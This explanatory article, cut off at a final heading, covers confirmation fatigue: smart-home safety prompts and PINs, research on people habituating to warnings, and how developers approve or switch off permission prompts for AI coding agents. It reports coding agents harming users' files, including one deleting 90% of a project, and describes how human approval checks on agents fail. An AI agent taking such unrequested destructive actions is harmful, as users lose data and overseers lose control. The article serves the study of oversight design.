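# Confirmation fatigue and user override of safety prompts on connected devices

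## How connected devices ask before acting

Confirmation fatigue, which people who write about AI agents usually call approval fatigue, is the decline in a person's scrutiny as they face more and more requests for approval. It matters for connected devices (physical devices, such as locks, heaters, ovens and garage doors, that someone can command over a network) because their makers often rely on safety prompts, which ask a person for approval, a PIN or other input before the device carries out a command. A prompt protects a home only while the person answering it reads it and is prepared to refuse. Many people stop reading repeated prompts, partly through habituation, the weakening of a response as the same stimulus recurs. Others override the prompt, which means removing or weakening the safeguard, by deleting a PIN, lengthening a timer or choosing "always allow".

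For most of the history of these products, the person who answered the prompt had given the command a few seconds earlier. With AI agents, which choose and send commands themselves to carry out a user's request, the prompt may concern a command the user has never thought of.

### The path of a command

When someone tells an Amazon Alexa speaker to lock the front door, the command typically passes through two companies' servers before it reaches the lock. Amazon's service converts the words into a directive, a short message in a standard format. It sends the directive to an add-on, which is software written by the lock's maker for Alexa. According to Amazon's *Understand Smart Home Security Add-ons*, every request also carries an access token, a credential that gives access to the customer's account on the maker's servers (the "device cloud"). The device cloud operates the lock and reports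 whether the bolt is locked, unlocked or jammed.

Connected devices usually act on a command within seconds. Amazon asks lock makers in its reference documentation to send an interim reply if the hardware needs more than five seconds. Users have no natural pause in which to reconsider, so the device has to add one by prompting them.

When an agent issues a command, the platform receives a request written by software instead of a person's spoken words, and the command then travels much as before. A prompt can interrupt it in the app where the agent runs, on the platform, or in the device maker's service. Alarm.com, whose service connects home alarms, locks and garage doors, has put a prompt in its own Alexa add-on. According to *Alarm.com Skill Enable secure commands*, customers must separately allow "secure commands", which unlock a door, open the garage or disarm the alarm panel, and a four-digit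 PIN protects them.

A prompt covers only the commands that pass through the system that issues it. If a voice platform requires a PIN, that PIN does not protect against commands that reach the device cloud another way, such as through the lock maker's own phone app. Adding an agent to a home creates another route for commands, so the designer cannot assume that the existing prompts will cover it.

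### Google Home's yes-or-no question and PIN

Google lets device makers decide when to interrupt the user, and its voice assistant then asks the question. *Secondary User Verification*, Google's documentation for device makers, calls these prompts challenges. The two types are an acknowledgement, which needs only a yes, and a PIN.

Some commands need the user's acknowledgement before they are carried out. Suppose a user asks Google Assistant to switch the air conditioner to heat. Assistant sends the command to the manufacturer's cloud, which withholds the change and returns a "challenge needed" error code, along with the settings that would result: heating mode, with a target of 28 degrees. Assistant then asks whether the user is sure about setting the heat to 28 degrees. If the user says yes, Assistant resends the command with an added field that records the acknowledgement, and the cloud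 carries it out.

The user in that example never mentioned 28 degrees, so the question contains new information and perhaps a reason to say no. In Google's simpler example, a user asks for a dimmer living room light and Assistant replies, "Dimming the living room light. Are you sure?" This question adds no new information, and someone who has just asked for exactly that will almost always say yes. It is a nuisance prompt, one about a harmless action that the user wanted.

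The PIN exchange starts the same way. A user says "Unlock the door", the maker's cloud returns an error that calls for a PIN, and Assistant says, "Can I have your security code?" The user says the PIN, Assistant resends the command with it, and the maker's cloud checks it. If the PIN is wrong, Assistant says so and asks again. After too many failures, the maker can end the exchange, and Assistant then sends the user to the device's own app. If the device running Assistant has a screen, the PIN and the yes-or-no question appear on it.

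A spoken "yes" to a confirmation prompt shows that someone within earshot agreed, while a correct PIN shows that the speaker knows a secret. For security devices, Google recommends a PIN and advises against a simple acknowledgement. A PIN is evidence of who is speaking, but it is little evidence that the person has considered the command, because an owner can recite four digits as automatically as saying "yes".

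Makers may attach a challenge to any device, and may make it depend on circumstances. Google's example is a door that asks only when the owner's electronic key fob is not nearby. For some combinations of device and action, though, Google will not certify a product without the PIN:

| Device | Actions that require a PIN |
|---|---|
| Camera | Turning it on or off |
| Door, garage door, gate or window | Opening or closing it |
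| Any lock | Unlocking |
| Alarm system | Disarming, or cancelling a disarm |
| Router or other network device | Rebooting, updating software, changing network controls |

Google also requires one acknowledgement, for temperature changes on air conditioners in Japan. The rest of the list concerns intruders getting in or getting past the equipment that would record or report them. Ovens and space heaters are not on the list. Their makers may add a challenge, but Google does not require one, even though a heater that turns on next to a curtain can do more harm than an open gate.

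Google wrote these rules for Google Assistant. Gemini for Home, which is built on Google's AI models, has since replaced it on the company's speakers, displays, cameras and doorbells, according to Engadget's *Google updates Gemini for Home with AI-powered camera automations*.

### Alexa's voice unlock

Amazon let Alexa lock doors about a year before it let Alexa unlock them. Unlocking arrived in May 2018, when Security Sales & Integration's *Alexa Voice Unlocking Skill Comes to Schlage Smart Locks* (2018) reported the feature for two Schlage locks. The lock makers August and Yale soon added it too.

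Unlocking a door through Alexa is off by default. To turn it on, the owner opens the Alexa app, re-enters the Amazon account's email address and password, and creates a PIN, as Consumer Reports described at the launch. Anyone who asks Alexa to unlock the door must then speak the PIN every time. After three failed attempts, the door stays locked and voice unlocking is disabled until the owner repeats the setup in the app, according to Schlage (2023). Amazon's current developer documentation describes the same default, with unlocking through Alexa disabled until the owner edits the device's settings in the app.

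Amazon seems to check the PIN itself, since the directive it sends to the lock maker has an empty payload, with no place for a PIN. In Google's design, the maker's cloud checks the PIN.

Guests and children can overhear a PIN spoken aloud. Schlage recommends changing the PIN regularly, like a computer password. It also notes that owners can add unlocking to an Alexa routine, a stored sequence of actions that one phrase or event sets off. Routines were an early step away from commands in which a person names one device and one action, then waits to see it happen.

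### What changes when an agent sends the commands

In a home where one agent controls all the connected devices, an adult might tell it to get the house ready for the night. The agent then locks the front door, closes the garage, turns down the thermostat, and switches off the oven, space heater and lights. That single request produces six or more commands. If each one triggers a prompt, the adult has to answer at least six questions about actions they very likely wanted.

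Home Assistant is free software that people run in their own homes to control devices from many manufacturers. *Building the AI-powered local smart home* (Home Assistant, 2025) explains that, by default, the software's built-in assistant handles plain instructions such as "Turn on the kitchen light" without an AI model and passes on only what it cannot understand. A remark like "It's dark in the kitchen, can you help?" names no action, so it goes to the AI, which has to work out what to do. Confirming an action is harder after a vague remark than after a plain instruction, because people have to judge the AI's interpretation rather than check their own words, but the confirmation is also more useful if they do so.

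Some commands run well after someone requests them. Engadget reported that Google has begun to let Gemini build automations that run when a camera detects something. The documentation for openHAB, another home automation platform that AI apps can control, includes sample requests to turn off the kitchen light at 10pm and turn on the porch light every day at sunset. When such a command runs, the person who asked for it may be driving or asleep. A confirmation prompt then has to wait, expire, or wake someone up, and a person woken at two in the morning has a strong incentive to approve the command just to get back to sleep.

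A spoken PIN suits this situation poorly because it relies on a person being in the room. If the household gave the agent the PIN, commands would still go through, but the PIN would then prove only that the agent has it.

### What Google and Home Assistant let agents do

Google has dealt with front doors by forbidding the action. On September 16, 2026, it opened early access to Home MCP (Li, 2026, *Google Home MCP lets Antigravity, Claude, OpenClaw, & more control your smart home*). MCP, or Model Context Protocol, is a common standard that lets AI apps use the functions of other software. Any agent that supports it can now connect to a Google Home, including Anthropic's Claude, Google's own Antigravity, Hermes, and OpenClaw. A connected agent can reach all the devices in the home and their history. It can summarize what the children did after school from several cameras, count the week's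 loads of laundry, and carry out what Google calls "asynchronous or proactive" tasks, announcing over a speaker when it has finished.

In *Home MCP*, its announcement to developers, Google states that it limits the rate of commands and prohibits "sensitive actions like unlocking doors", even if the user has a PIN. Google had earlier set limits on its own software too, warning when it previewed a Google Home extension for the Gemini phone app that the extension could not perform some actions on gates, cameras, locks, doors and garage doors. For the actions that Home MCP permits, Google warns that the connection "can result in unexpected or even undesired behavior", depending on the agent.

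Few households can connect AI agents to Google Home yet. Early access is in English only and limited to US subscribers to Google's $20-a-month Premium Advanced plan. The owner must also create a project on Google's cloud service and configure its sign-in credentials. Google suggests asking the agent for help with this setup (Constantin, 2026, *Google Home opens to Claude, OpenClaw and other AI agents*).

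Home Assistant leaves much more to the owner. Its guide to connecting AI apps, *Model Context Protocol*, describes two built-in sets of tools. "Device control" can read and operate only the devices and sensors the owner has exposed to voice assistants. The other set, "Home Assistant", can read everything, including logs and history, and perform any action in the system, but only administrators can use it. In a new installation, the main address for AI apps offers both sets, plus any that later additions to the system bring. A read-only option is off by default. Owners can limit access by unticking sets of tools or by giving the AI app a separate address that offers only device control.

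An owner who accepts the defaults and signs in as an administrator gives the agent a way to operate the front-door lock. The remaining safeguard is a prompt in the AI app. Claude, for instance, asks permission before it uses a tool, unless the user has chosen to always allow that tool. But one tool, "Call action", covers every kind of action, so a user who permanently approves it while adjusting the lights has, on this description, also approved its use on the lock and the heater.

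Under Google's ban, the agent cannot let a plumber in while everyone is at work. Home Assistant allows this, but safety then depends on the owner's settings and the app's prompt. Designers can vary the policy by action, sorting actions into confirmation tiers that the system handles differently. Depending on its tier, an action may run freely, run with a notice to the user, require the user's approval, require proof of identity, or never run. Google's acknowledgement belongs to the approval tier and its PIN to the proof-of-identity tier, while unlocking a door through Home MCP belongs to the tier that never runs.

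### Three ways a safeguard fails

Suppose the agent in the example household misreads a message about a cold bedroom and tries to start the space heater at one in the morning, next to a pile of laundry. The system is set to ask first, but the prompt can still fail to protect anyone, in three ways.

The adults may not notice the request if their phone is face down and muted, or if it arrives among a dozen other notifications. If nobody answers, the outcome depends on the default the designer chose. The heater stays off if an unanswered request lapses, but comes on if the system treats a minute without a reply as consent.

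One of the adults may also approve the prompt without thinking. It is the twentieth request since breakfast and the other nineteen were fine, so they tap "yes" before reading the word "heater". This failure is hard to detect afterwards because the log shows only a prompt and what looks like willing approval. The catch rate, which is the share of harmful actions that a reviewer refuses, has collapsed, even though users may still answer every prompt.

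A prompt may also fail to appear because someone has switched it off. For example, one adult in a household grew tired of confirming the lights and chose "always allow" weeks earlier, and that permission also covered the heater. The other adult may not know this and may still expect a prompt before the heater turns on.

The remedies conflict with each other. A louder, more insistent prompt is easier to notice but also more annoying, which gives users a reason to choose "always allow". Asking about fewer things should leave people with more attention for each request, but it also means the device takes some actions without asking.

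## How attention falls as prompts repeat

Most measurements of how people respond to repeated prompts come from security warnings on computers and phones. Like device prompts, these warnings interrupt someone who is trying to get something done, and a tap or two makes them go away. Researchers have studied them for about twenty years and disagree about why people dismiss them. One explanation is that people stop noticing the warnings' content, and another is that they have learned, often correctly, that most warnings are not worth reading.

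### Habituation, recovery and generalization

People can habituate to prompts without deciding to ignore them. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) explains habituation with dual-process theory, which psychologists proposed in 1970. When a person first sees a prompt, the brain forms a mental model of it. It automatically compares later prompts with that model and, if they match, suppresses its response and relies on the model. In effect, the person answers a remembered prompt, which may differ from the one on the screen. A prompt that clearly differs from the model gets attention again.

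Because habituation is a kind of learning, it fades as people forget. After a break from the prompt, some of the original response returns, which psychologists call recovery. Vance and colleagues expected a day's break to restore only part of the response, and to restore less each day as people's mental model of the prompt became more stable.

Generalization is the spread of habituation from one message to others that look like it. After dismissing hundreds of similar-looking boxes about other things, a person can be habituated to a warning they have never seen.

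Tiredness reduces a person's response to everything, while habituation reduces it only for the familiar prompt and others that look like it. The term "confirmation fatigue" covers both, but rest helps with tiredness, whereas a prompt that looks new helps with habituation.

### Five days in a brain scanner

In their first experiment, Vance and colleagues scanned the brains of 15 people aged 19 to 29 on five consecutive days and tracked their eye movements at the same time. Each day, participants saw 260 images for three seconds each. These included 40 security warnings, which appeared four times a day. Half the warnings always looked the same, and the other half were "polymorphic", meaning their appearance changed. One showing had a warning symbol, another a red background, and the other two a jiggling or zooming animation. Participants rated the severity of each warning, which gave them a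 reason to keep looking.

Participants' average number of fixations, or places where the eye comes to rest, fell from 9.1 per image on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth. Activity in several brain regions also fell, both within sessions and from day to day. The researchers estimated that fixations on a warning fell by about three-quarters of a fixation over its four showings in a day and rose by 0.37 overnight, recovering about half of the loss. The brain scans showed recovery on the second, third and fourth days but no significant recovery on the fifth.

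Changing the appearance slowed the decline on both measures, although it did not increase the overnight recovery.

Few people see 260 images in half an hour in ordinary life, and someone who only glances at a warning may still recognize it at once and refuse. The second experiment therefore measured what people did.

### Three weeks of app permissions

Vance and colleagues built an Android app store and told 134 students that it had no connection to the research team. Each weekday for three weeks, students picked three of ten little-known apps, installed them on their own phones and ranked them. Whenever they clicked to download an app, the store listed the permissions the app requested. Many lists contained only harmless permissions, such as setting an alarm or changing the wallpaper. Others included one of four permissions that the researchers had told students never to accept: charging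 purchases to their credit card, deleting their photos, recording from the microphone at any time, and selling their browsing data. Students had to pass a quiz on these four before they started, and the researchers warned them that they might lose course credit if they reviewed too many risky apps.

The analysis covered the 102 students who took part on at least seven days. They saw 7,248 permission warnings, an average of about 71 each, or 4.74 per weekday. Of these warnings, 2,695 contained a forbidden permission, and the share of those that students refused is a catch rate in the strict sense.

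At the start, students refused 87% of the risky apps. Among the 55 students whose warnings always looked the same, refusals fell to 55% by the end. The other 47 saw warnings that changed at random, with the store rotating through 16 designs four at a time, and they still refused 76% at the end. Varying the design therefore reduced the drop from 32 percentage points to 11.

The students do not seem to have changed their minds about the risk. At the end of the three weeks, they rated their concern about the forbidden permissions at an average of 6.03 out of 7, compared with 1.97 for the harmless ones. People may overstate their concern in a survey, but these students could still tell the two kinds apart when asked, which many of them had failed to do when responding to the prompts.

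### A worked example from the fitted curve

The researchers fitted a logistic model, which predicts the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, to the 2,695 risky warnings. For a student whose warnings always looked the same, the probability *p* of refusing the *n*th warning follows from

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = 2.082 − 0.027*n*

The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds of refusal. At the first warning, the right side is 2.055, which gives odds of about 7.8 to 1 and a refusal probability of 89%. Students saw an average of 71 warnings each, and at the 71st the right side is 0.165, which gives odds of about 1.2 to 1 and a probability of 54%. For changing warnings, the model adds 0.238 to the starting value and reduces the drop per warning to 0.012.

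| Warning number | Refusal, fixed appearance | Refusal, changing appearance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 91% |
| 20 | 82% | 89% |
| 40 | 73% | 86% |
| 71 | 54% | 81% |

The last figure for changing warnings is higher than the 76% the researchers observed. Without the 0.238 head start, which is not significantly different from zero, the model gives 77%.

The model also estimates that a break of a day or more raises the log-odds of refusing the next risky warning by 0.787, enough to offset the effect of about 29 earlier warnings. At the 71st warning, this would raise refusal from 54% to about 72%. The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 0.414. It meets the usual threshold for significance in the one-sided test the researchers used, but would fall just short in a two-sided test.

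Applying this curve to a home is a guess. If the household from the bedtime example answers six prompts a night, it reaches the 71st in 12 days. The formula predicts that after a month, or 180 prompts, the adults would refuse only 6% of harmful requests. But 180 prompts is far outside the range of the data, and the study does not rule out a decline that levels off well before then.

Two differences from the study probably make catch rates lower at home. More than a third of the students' warnings contained a forbidden permission, while an agent that works reasonably well might make one harmful request in several hundred. The students also knew exactly which four permissions to look for, and a household would have no such list. Other differences could make catch rates higher at home, because a heater next to a pile of laundry is more alarming than the sale of browsing data, and the adults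 have no assignment to install three apps a day. Differences between students explained more of the variation in refusals than the number of warnings, their design and the rest periods combined, so two adults in the same home may have very different catch rates.

### When one prompt dulls another

The students in the app-store study saw one kind of warning, but a home with an agent produces many messages that look alike, most of them trivial. The habit of dismissing these could generalize to the rare message that matters.

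Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019), in *The Fog of Warnings*, tested this with 600 people recruited online. The participants sorted pictures of Batman into drawings and photographs, with ten seconds for each. After each picture, a small box reported their score, and they had to click "continue" to dismiss it. A simulated Firefox security message replaced this box after the first picture for half the participants, and after the fifteenth for the rest, who had by then dismissed 14 score boxes.

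Two of the four security messages looked much like the score box. One asked for access to the participant's location, and the other for permission to install a browser extension. About 25% of participants accepted the location request when it came first, compared with about 46% after 14 score boxes. For the extension, acceptance rose from about 25% to 39%. The other two messages were about saving a program and opening a spreadsheet with macros (small built-in programs). They looked quite different from the score box, and their acceptance rates did not rise significantly.

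To check for tiredness, the researchers showed some participants a picture of a yellow duck instead of a security message. People responded to the duck about as quickly after 14 score boxes as after none, which suggests that they were not simply tired. The researchers acknowledge that participants may instead have become absorbed in the task or learned where to click, and that the message about saving a program may have seemed out of place among pictures of Batman. In a real home, clicking by learned movement would be just as dangerous as a lapse of attention, but a designer would address it by moving the button.

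Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2025) followed this up with three experiments, two in the field and one using brain scans, in a journal paper with the same main title, *The Fog of Warnings*. They again found that habituation to ordinary notifications spreads to security warnings, and that this happens less when the warnings look different or require a different kind of response. They also argued that because the process is unconscious, it may affect even people who can tell a warning from a notification. If so, teaching a household which prompts are serious would not be enough.

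In Google's example from the previous section, Assistant asks "Are you sure?" before it dims a light. If it asks about the space heater in the same voice and words, each unnecessary question about the light makes the heater question a little easier to approve without thinking. A prompt that arrives as a phone notification must also compete with other notifications for attention. Vance and colleagues cite an analysis of 40,191 Android users, who received an average of 26 notifications a day.

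### Twenty-five million browser warnings

Field data from browsers shows that prompts can work, even though these experiments might suggest otherwise. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) measured how people responded to 25.4 million security warnings in Google Chrome and Mozilla Firefox, mostly in May and June 2013. Each warning filled the page but let people continue. The table shows the click-through rate, which is the share of warnings that people bypassed.

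| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware (the site may infect the computer) | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing (the site may be a fake that steals passwords) | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL (the browser cannot verify the site's identity) | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Nearly all the malware and phishing warnings were correct, so the click-through rates mean that people turned back from between 77% and 93% of the dangerous sites they were warned about. SSL warnings are harder to interpret. They appear when something is wrong with a site's certificate, the digital document that proves its identity. An attacker may be intercepting the connection, but often the site's owner has just misconfigured the server. An earlier study that Akhawe and Felt cite found that a fifth of the thousand most popular sites using SSL triggered a false warning this way. Someone who clicks through may be making a mistake or correctly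 spotting a false alarm, and the browsers could not distinguish the two.

Chrome's high click-through rate on SSL warnings has several possible causes. Firefox remembered a user's decision to trust a site, whereas Chrome asked again on every visit. Akhawe and Felt give the example of a person who turns back from one site with a faulty certificate but visits another nine times. That person has a click-through rate of 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome for the same choices. Chrome also blocked some important sites outright when their certificates failed, which kept cases where people would probably have been more cautious out of its figures. Akhawe and Felt estimate that this could account for up to 15 points of the 37-point gap. Extra clicks seem to matter little, since Chrome users got past malware warnings more often than Firefox users even though Chrome required two clicks and Firefox only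 one.

Some details do look like habituation. Chrome's most common certificate error made up 56% of its SSL warnings, and people clicked through it 82% of the time. Expired certificates made up 18%, and people clicked through those warnings 57% of the time. People also dismissed the common error faster. About half of its click-throughs happened within 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for expired certificates. But the common error may also have been harmless more often. Akhawe and Felt did not follow individuals over time, so they could not tell whether people paid less attention to their hundredth warning than to their first.

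The number of warnings per person also makes it harder to explain click-through by repetition alone. Chrome installations that showed any SSL warnings averaged fewer than four in about five weeks. The app-store students saw more than that in a typical day. Chrome users may have brought habits from earlier years or from other pop-ups, but four warnings in five weeks do little to explain a 70% click-through rate. The high share of false alarms seems at least as likely a cause.

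### The case that dismissal is reasonable

Before the browser data existed, Microsoft researcher Herley (2009) argued in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* that people who ignore security warnings are behaving rationally, although security experts often describe them as lazy or careless. He reasoned that security advice protects users from a small direct loss but imposes a much larger burden of time and effort. On SSL warnings, he wrote in the abstract, which Schneier (2009) reproduced in *Users Rationally Rejecting Security Advice*, that "fully 100% of certificate error warnings appear to be false positives".

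*Rational Rejection of Security Advice* (Roitzsch, 2010) compares the losses from phishing with the value of the time users spend avoiding it. Estimated losses in the United States were $60 million a year across 180 million people online, or $0.33 each, which is 2.6 minutes of work at the minimum wage. Any precaution that takes an average user more than 2.6 minutes a year therefore costs more than the losses it could prevent, even if it works perfectly. Checking web addresses for one minute a day takes about six hours a year, some 140 times the loss. Banks often refund victims, which makes the effort even harder for an individual to justify.

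The same reasoning applies to a household with an agent. Suppose one prompt in 500 concerns a harmful action, and reading a prompt properly takes five seconds. The adults must then spend about 42 minutes reading for each harmful action they catch. That is well worth the time to prevent a fire, but not to avoid leaving a light on in the hall.

Herley's argument is therefore strong for trivial actions and weak for dangerous ones. A household could in principle read only the prompts that matter, but generalization makes this difficult. The adults may reasonably stop reading prompts about lights, and the habit may then spread to prompts about the heater, where it is not reasonable. They also have to read part of a prompt to know whether it is trivial.

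The browser figures fit Herley's account fairly well, since people mostly heeded the two kinds of warning that were nearly always right and often bypassed SSL warnings, which were often wrong. But Chrome also showed SSL warnings far more often than the other two kinds, so habituation would predict much the same pattern.

### How to tell inattention from reasoned dismissal

A person may recognize a harmless request in a second, so a quick tap does not prove inattention. Asking people what they have just approved is more informative. In a 2006 laboratory study that Akhawe and Felt describe, 15 of 22 participants quickly clicked through an SSL warning, and only one participant could later say what was in it. Researchers can also change the message without notice. Vance and colleagues cite an experiment in which people dismissed the same box many times in quick succession before its text changed,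 and only 14% noticed immediately.

Both tests show that people were not reading the prompts, but not why. Someone who has sensibly concluded that the prompts are worthless will not read them either. To separate the explanations, a researcher has to change one possible cause while holding the others constant.

If people are habituated, a new design or a day without prompts should restore some of their attention, even though the risk is the same. Neither should affect someone who has judged the prompts worthless, because neither is evidence about whether the heater is safe. In the app-store experiment, changing the design left refusals 21 points higher, and a day's rest seems to have helped too. No student suffered any harm from a risky app, so some may have concluded that the warnings were false alarms. Vance and colleagues reply that students who saw changing designs were also unharmed,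 yet kept refusing. That is good evidence that inattention caused much of the decline, unless the students took an unfamiliar design as a sign of greater danger. The 11-point fall among students who saw changing designs could be due to inattention or to a belief that the warnings were false alarms.

If people reason about whether to dismiss warnings, they should heed them more often when they learn that the danger is real, even if they see more of them. Something like this happened on February 9, 2013, when attackers compromised an advertising network and Chrome began to show malware warnings on popular sites such as YouTube and ABC News. *Your Reputation Precedes You* (Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues, 2014) reports that some news outlets advised people to heed the warnings, and that the day's click-through rate dropped from 15% to 8%. It returned to 15% once the warnings disappeared from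 those sites. People evidently could pay attention when they had a reason to, although this was a single uncontrolled event.

People can also dismiss a warning after reasoning carefully from a false belief. Almuhimedi and colleagues examined 3.9 million Chrome malware warnings from early 2014 and found that people bypassed 25.4% of warnings about sites they had visited before, but only 13.1% about new sites. In a separate survey of 1,397 people, many explained that a well-known site was unlikely to contain malware, so the warning was probably a mistake. They did not seem to realize that attackers can take over reputable sites. Someone who has used the same space heater safely for five winters might dismiss a prompt about it for a similar reason, without considering that the agent may have misread a message or that the laundry has moved. *I'm trying not to get hacked* (2026), a study of security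 notifications, notes that researchers still attribute dismissals to both habituation and misunderstanding.

Each cause of override calls for a different design. If people have stopped noticing the prompt, the designer can vary its appearance and make serious prompts look different from routine ones. That will do little for people who read the prompt but expect a false alarm. They need prompts that are right more often. People who misunderstand the danger need the prompt to tell them what they are missing, for example that the heater is about to start while everyone is asleep.

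Changing a prompt's appearance also has a practical limit, because the designer must keep supplying new versions. With sixteen designs, most of the students kept refusing for three weeks, but a household may keep its heater for ten years. *Safety Nudges* (2026), a study of on-screen risk warnings for chatbot users, concludes that longer field trials are still needed to show whether such warnings hold attention once they are familiar.

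Removing nuisance prompts helps on either account. If the example household's agent asks only about the heater and not the other five bedtime actions, the adults reach their 71st prompt after ten weeks instead of 12 days. If all the harmful requests concern the heater, the adults also spend seven minutes reading prompts for each harmful request they catch, instead of 42.

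## What people do when an AI agent asks for approval

The students and browser users in the previous section responded to warnings about apps and websites they had chosen themselves, whereas an AI agent asks people to approve actions it has chosen. The most direct evidence on how people respond comes from coding agents, which write software and run commands on a developer's computer. Many of these agents ask permission before they run a command or change a file, and a developer may answer dozens or hundreds of these prompts a day.

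### One dangerous command per session

In August 2026, Anthropic made automated review the default for new sessions of Claude Code, its coding agent, on individual and team plans. Instead of a person, a program approves or blocks each action, which eliminates most of the prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that the company cites in support of the change.

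A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment instead of on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

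The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, a catch rate of 13.6%. Anthropic's automated review blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The published totals are enough to fill in the whole comparison:

| | Automated review blocked | Automated review allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers would have added little protection beyond automated review. They caught six of the 116 commands it missed, or about 5%.

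Refusals also fell as sessions went on. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated block rate stayed flat. This resembles the decline in the app-store experiment, but it may partly reflect which testers reached 50 prompts. People who click quickly get through more prompts, so they may have been less careful from the start. Anthropic does not say whether it chose the timing of the dangerous prompt at random.

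The testers' low refusal rate at the start of a session matters more than its later decline. Even early on, they approved about 83% of dangerous commands, so a remedy that removed all the fatigue within a session would still have left them approving about that share. The app-store students began by refusing 87% of risky apps, but they knew exactly what to refuse, while the testers had to work out from a command's text that it would do damage.

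### What a 97% approval rate can show

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Its earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. The company sees such rates as a sign that many people click without reading, though it accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

An approval rate can't show that users are careless unless we also know how many of the requests were harmful. Suppose one request in 200 is harmful and users catch 13.6% of those, as the testers did. If the same users began catching every harmful request and treated the harmless ones as before, their overall approval rate would fall only from 97% to about 96.6%. A designer tracking that rate would hardly notice the improvement.

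When Claude Code presents a plan of what it intends to do, users reject it 39% of the time, compared with 3% for requests for a single permission, so they do not approve everything by reflex. But a plan also gives them more to disagree with. A developer may reject one because it is clumsy or does more than they wanted. The higher rejection rate is evidence that people engage with plans, but it does not measure whether they would find a dangerous step hidden in one.

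The settings people change are better evidence of what they think of the prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one rule that lets it run certain commands without asking. About 5% allowed any command. Another 43% allowed general-purpose programs such as Python, which can run almost any code, so in practice those rules are nearly as broad. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. At some point, 62% had either turned prompts off altogether or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts off.

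All of these are overrides. The broad rules carry the same risk as permanently approving Home Assistant's "Call action" tool, which controls the lock as well as the lights.

Some people who turn off prompts supervise the agent by interrupting it instead. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic data in which new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Between the same two groups, interruptions rose from about 5% of the agent's steps to about 9%. Anthropic reads this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. That can work for a developer who is watching the screen and can restore a file, but it works badly for a lock because the door is open within seconds.

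### Harm in real sessions and public reports

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. It started with sessions that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts whose owners had agreed to this use of their data. A model then graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Severity ran from 0, for easily reversed actions such as overwriting a scratch file, to 10, for irreversible damage to a whole company. Deleting rows from a company's live database scored 7.

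Among flagged sessions in which people approved actions themselves, 6.3% contained harm of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested. With automated review, the figure was 2.4%.

These figures are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic does not report how often it flagged each kind. If, for example, its systems flagged 10 in every 1,000 manual sessions and 30 in every 1,000 automated ones, serious unrequested harm would occur in 0.63 of every 1,000 manual sessions and 0.72 of every 1,000 automated ones, which reverses the ranking. Users also chose their own mode. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, so manual sessions may include more work that could cause serious damage. The comparison is consistent with the experiment but could not establish the same point alone.

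In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports, dated from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing their access to files. ("YOLO mode" is slang for running an agent with its approval prompts off.) Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness that had not yet caused harm. Among the reports that made clear whether the user could recover, 40% involved some permanent loss.

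The researchers assigned each report one or more causes, and failures of user review contributed to 105 reports. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. In one case, a developer turned off delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

In 31 reports, with some overlap, a prompt appeared but gave the user too little information to tell what would happen, however carefully they read it. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, yet approving it authorizes whatever the script contains. When a user asked OpenAI's Codex to replace one word in a file, the prompt displayed a dense script and an option never to be asked about that editing command again.

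People seldom post about a session that went well, so these counts cannot show how often agents do damage or whether turning prompts off makes damage more likely. The 80 reports are 28% of the total, close to the quarter of Claude Code sessions that start with prompts off, although the reports cover 13 products and an earlier period. The reports are more useful for showing how approval fails, which is mostly because nobody was asked and less often because the question was impossible to understand.

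### How developers say they decide

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Respondents could pick several answers. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% that they skim them, and 21% that they approve by default. Some said they look at only one part, such as the file name (32%) or the command or title (25%).

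One third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, then noticed that the requests were all similar and "stopped caring". Another had a deadline in three hours and did not intend to read anything. But another interviewee grew more cautious after reading horror stories about agents.

Most said they pay attention selectively. About 77% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% at requests they did not expect. This would be a sensible way to ration effort if people always noticed which requests were risky, but someone who is skimming may not. If selective attention worked reliably, the testers in Anthropic's experiment should have stopped at the dangerous command.

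The survey records what people believe they do. About 70% said they pay close attention to permissions, which is hard to reconcile with a catch rate of 13.6%, even allowing for the different samples. One-third admitted to becoming less careful, and Salerno and colleagues suspect the true share is higher.

Many developers who carefully check the code an AI agent writes still often approve some of its actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers about how often they approved seven types of agent action without close review. Overall, 64% often did so for at least one type. The figure was 61% among developers who carefully checked most or all of their agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. Checking an agent's finished work and checking the actions it proposes along the way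 seem to be separate habits.

### How much weight the 13.6% can bear

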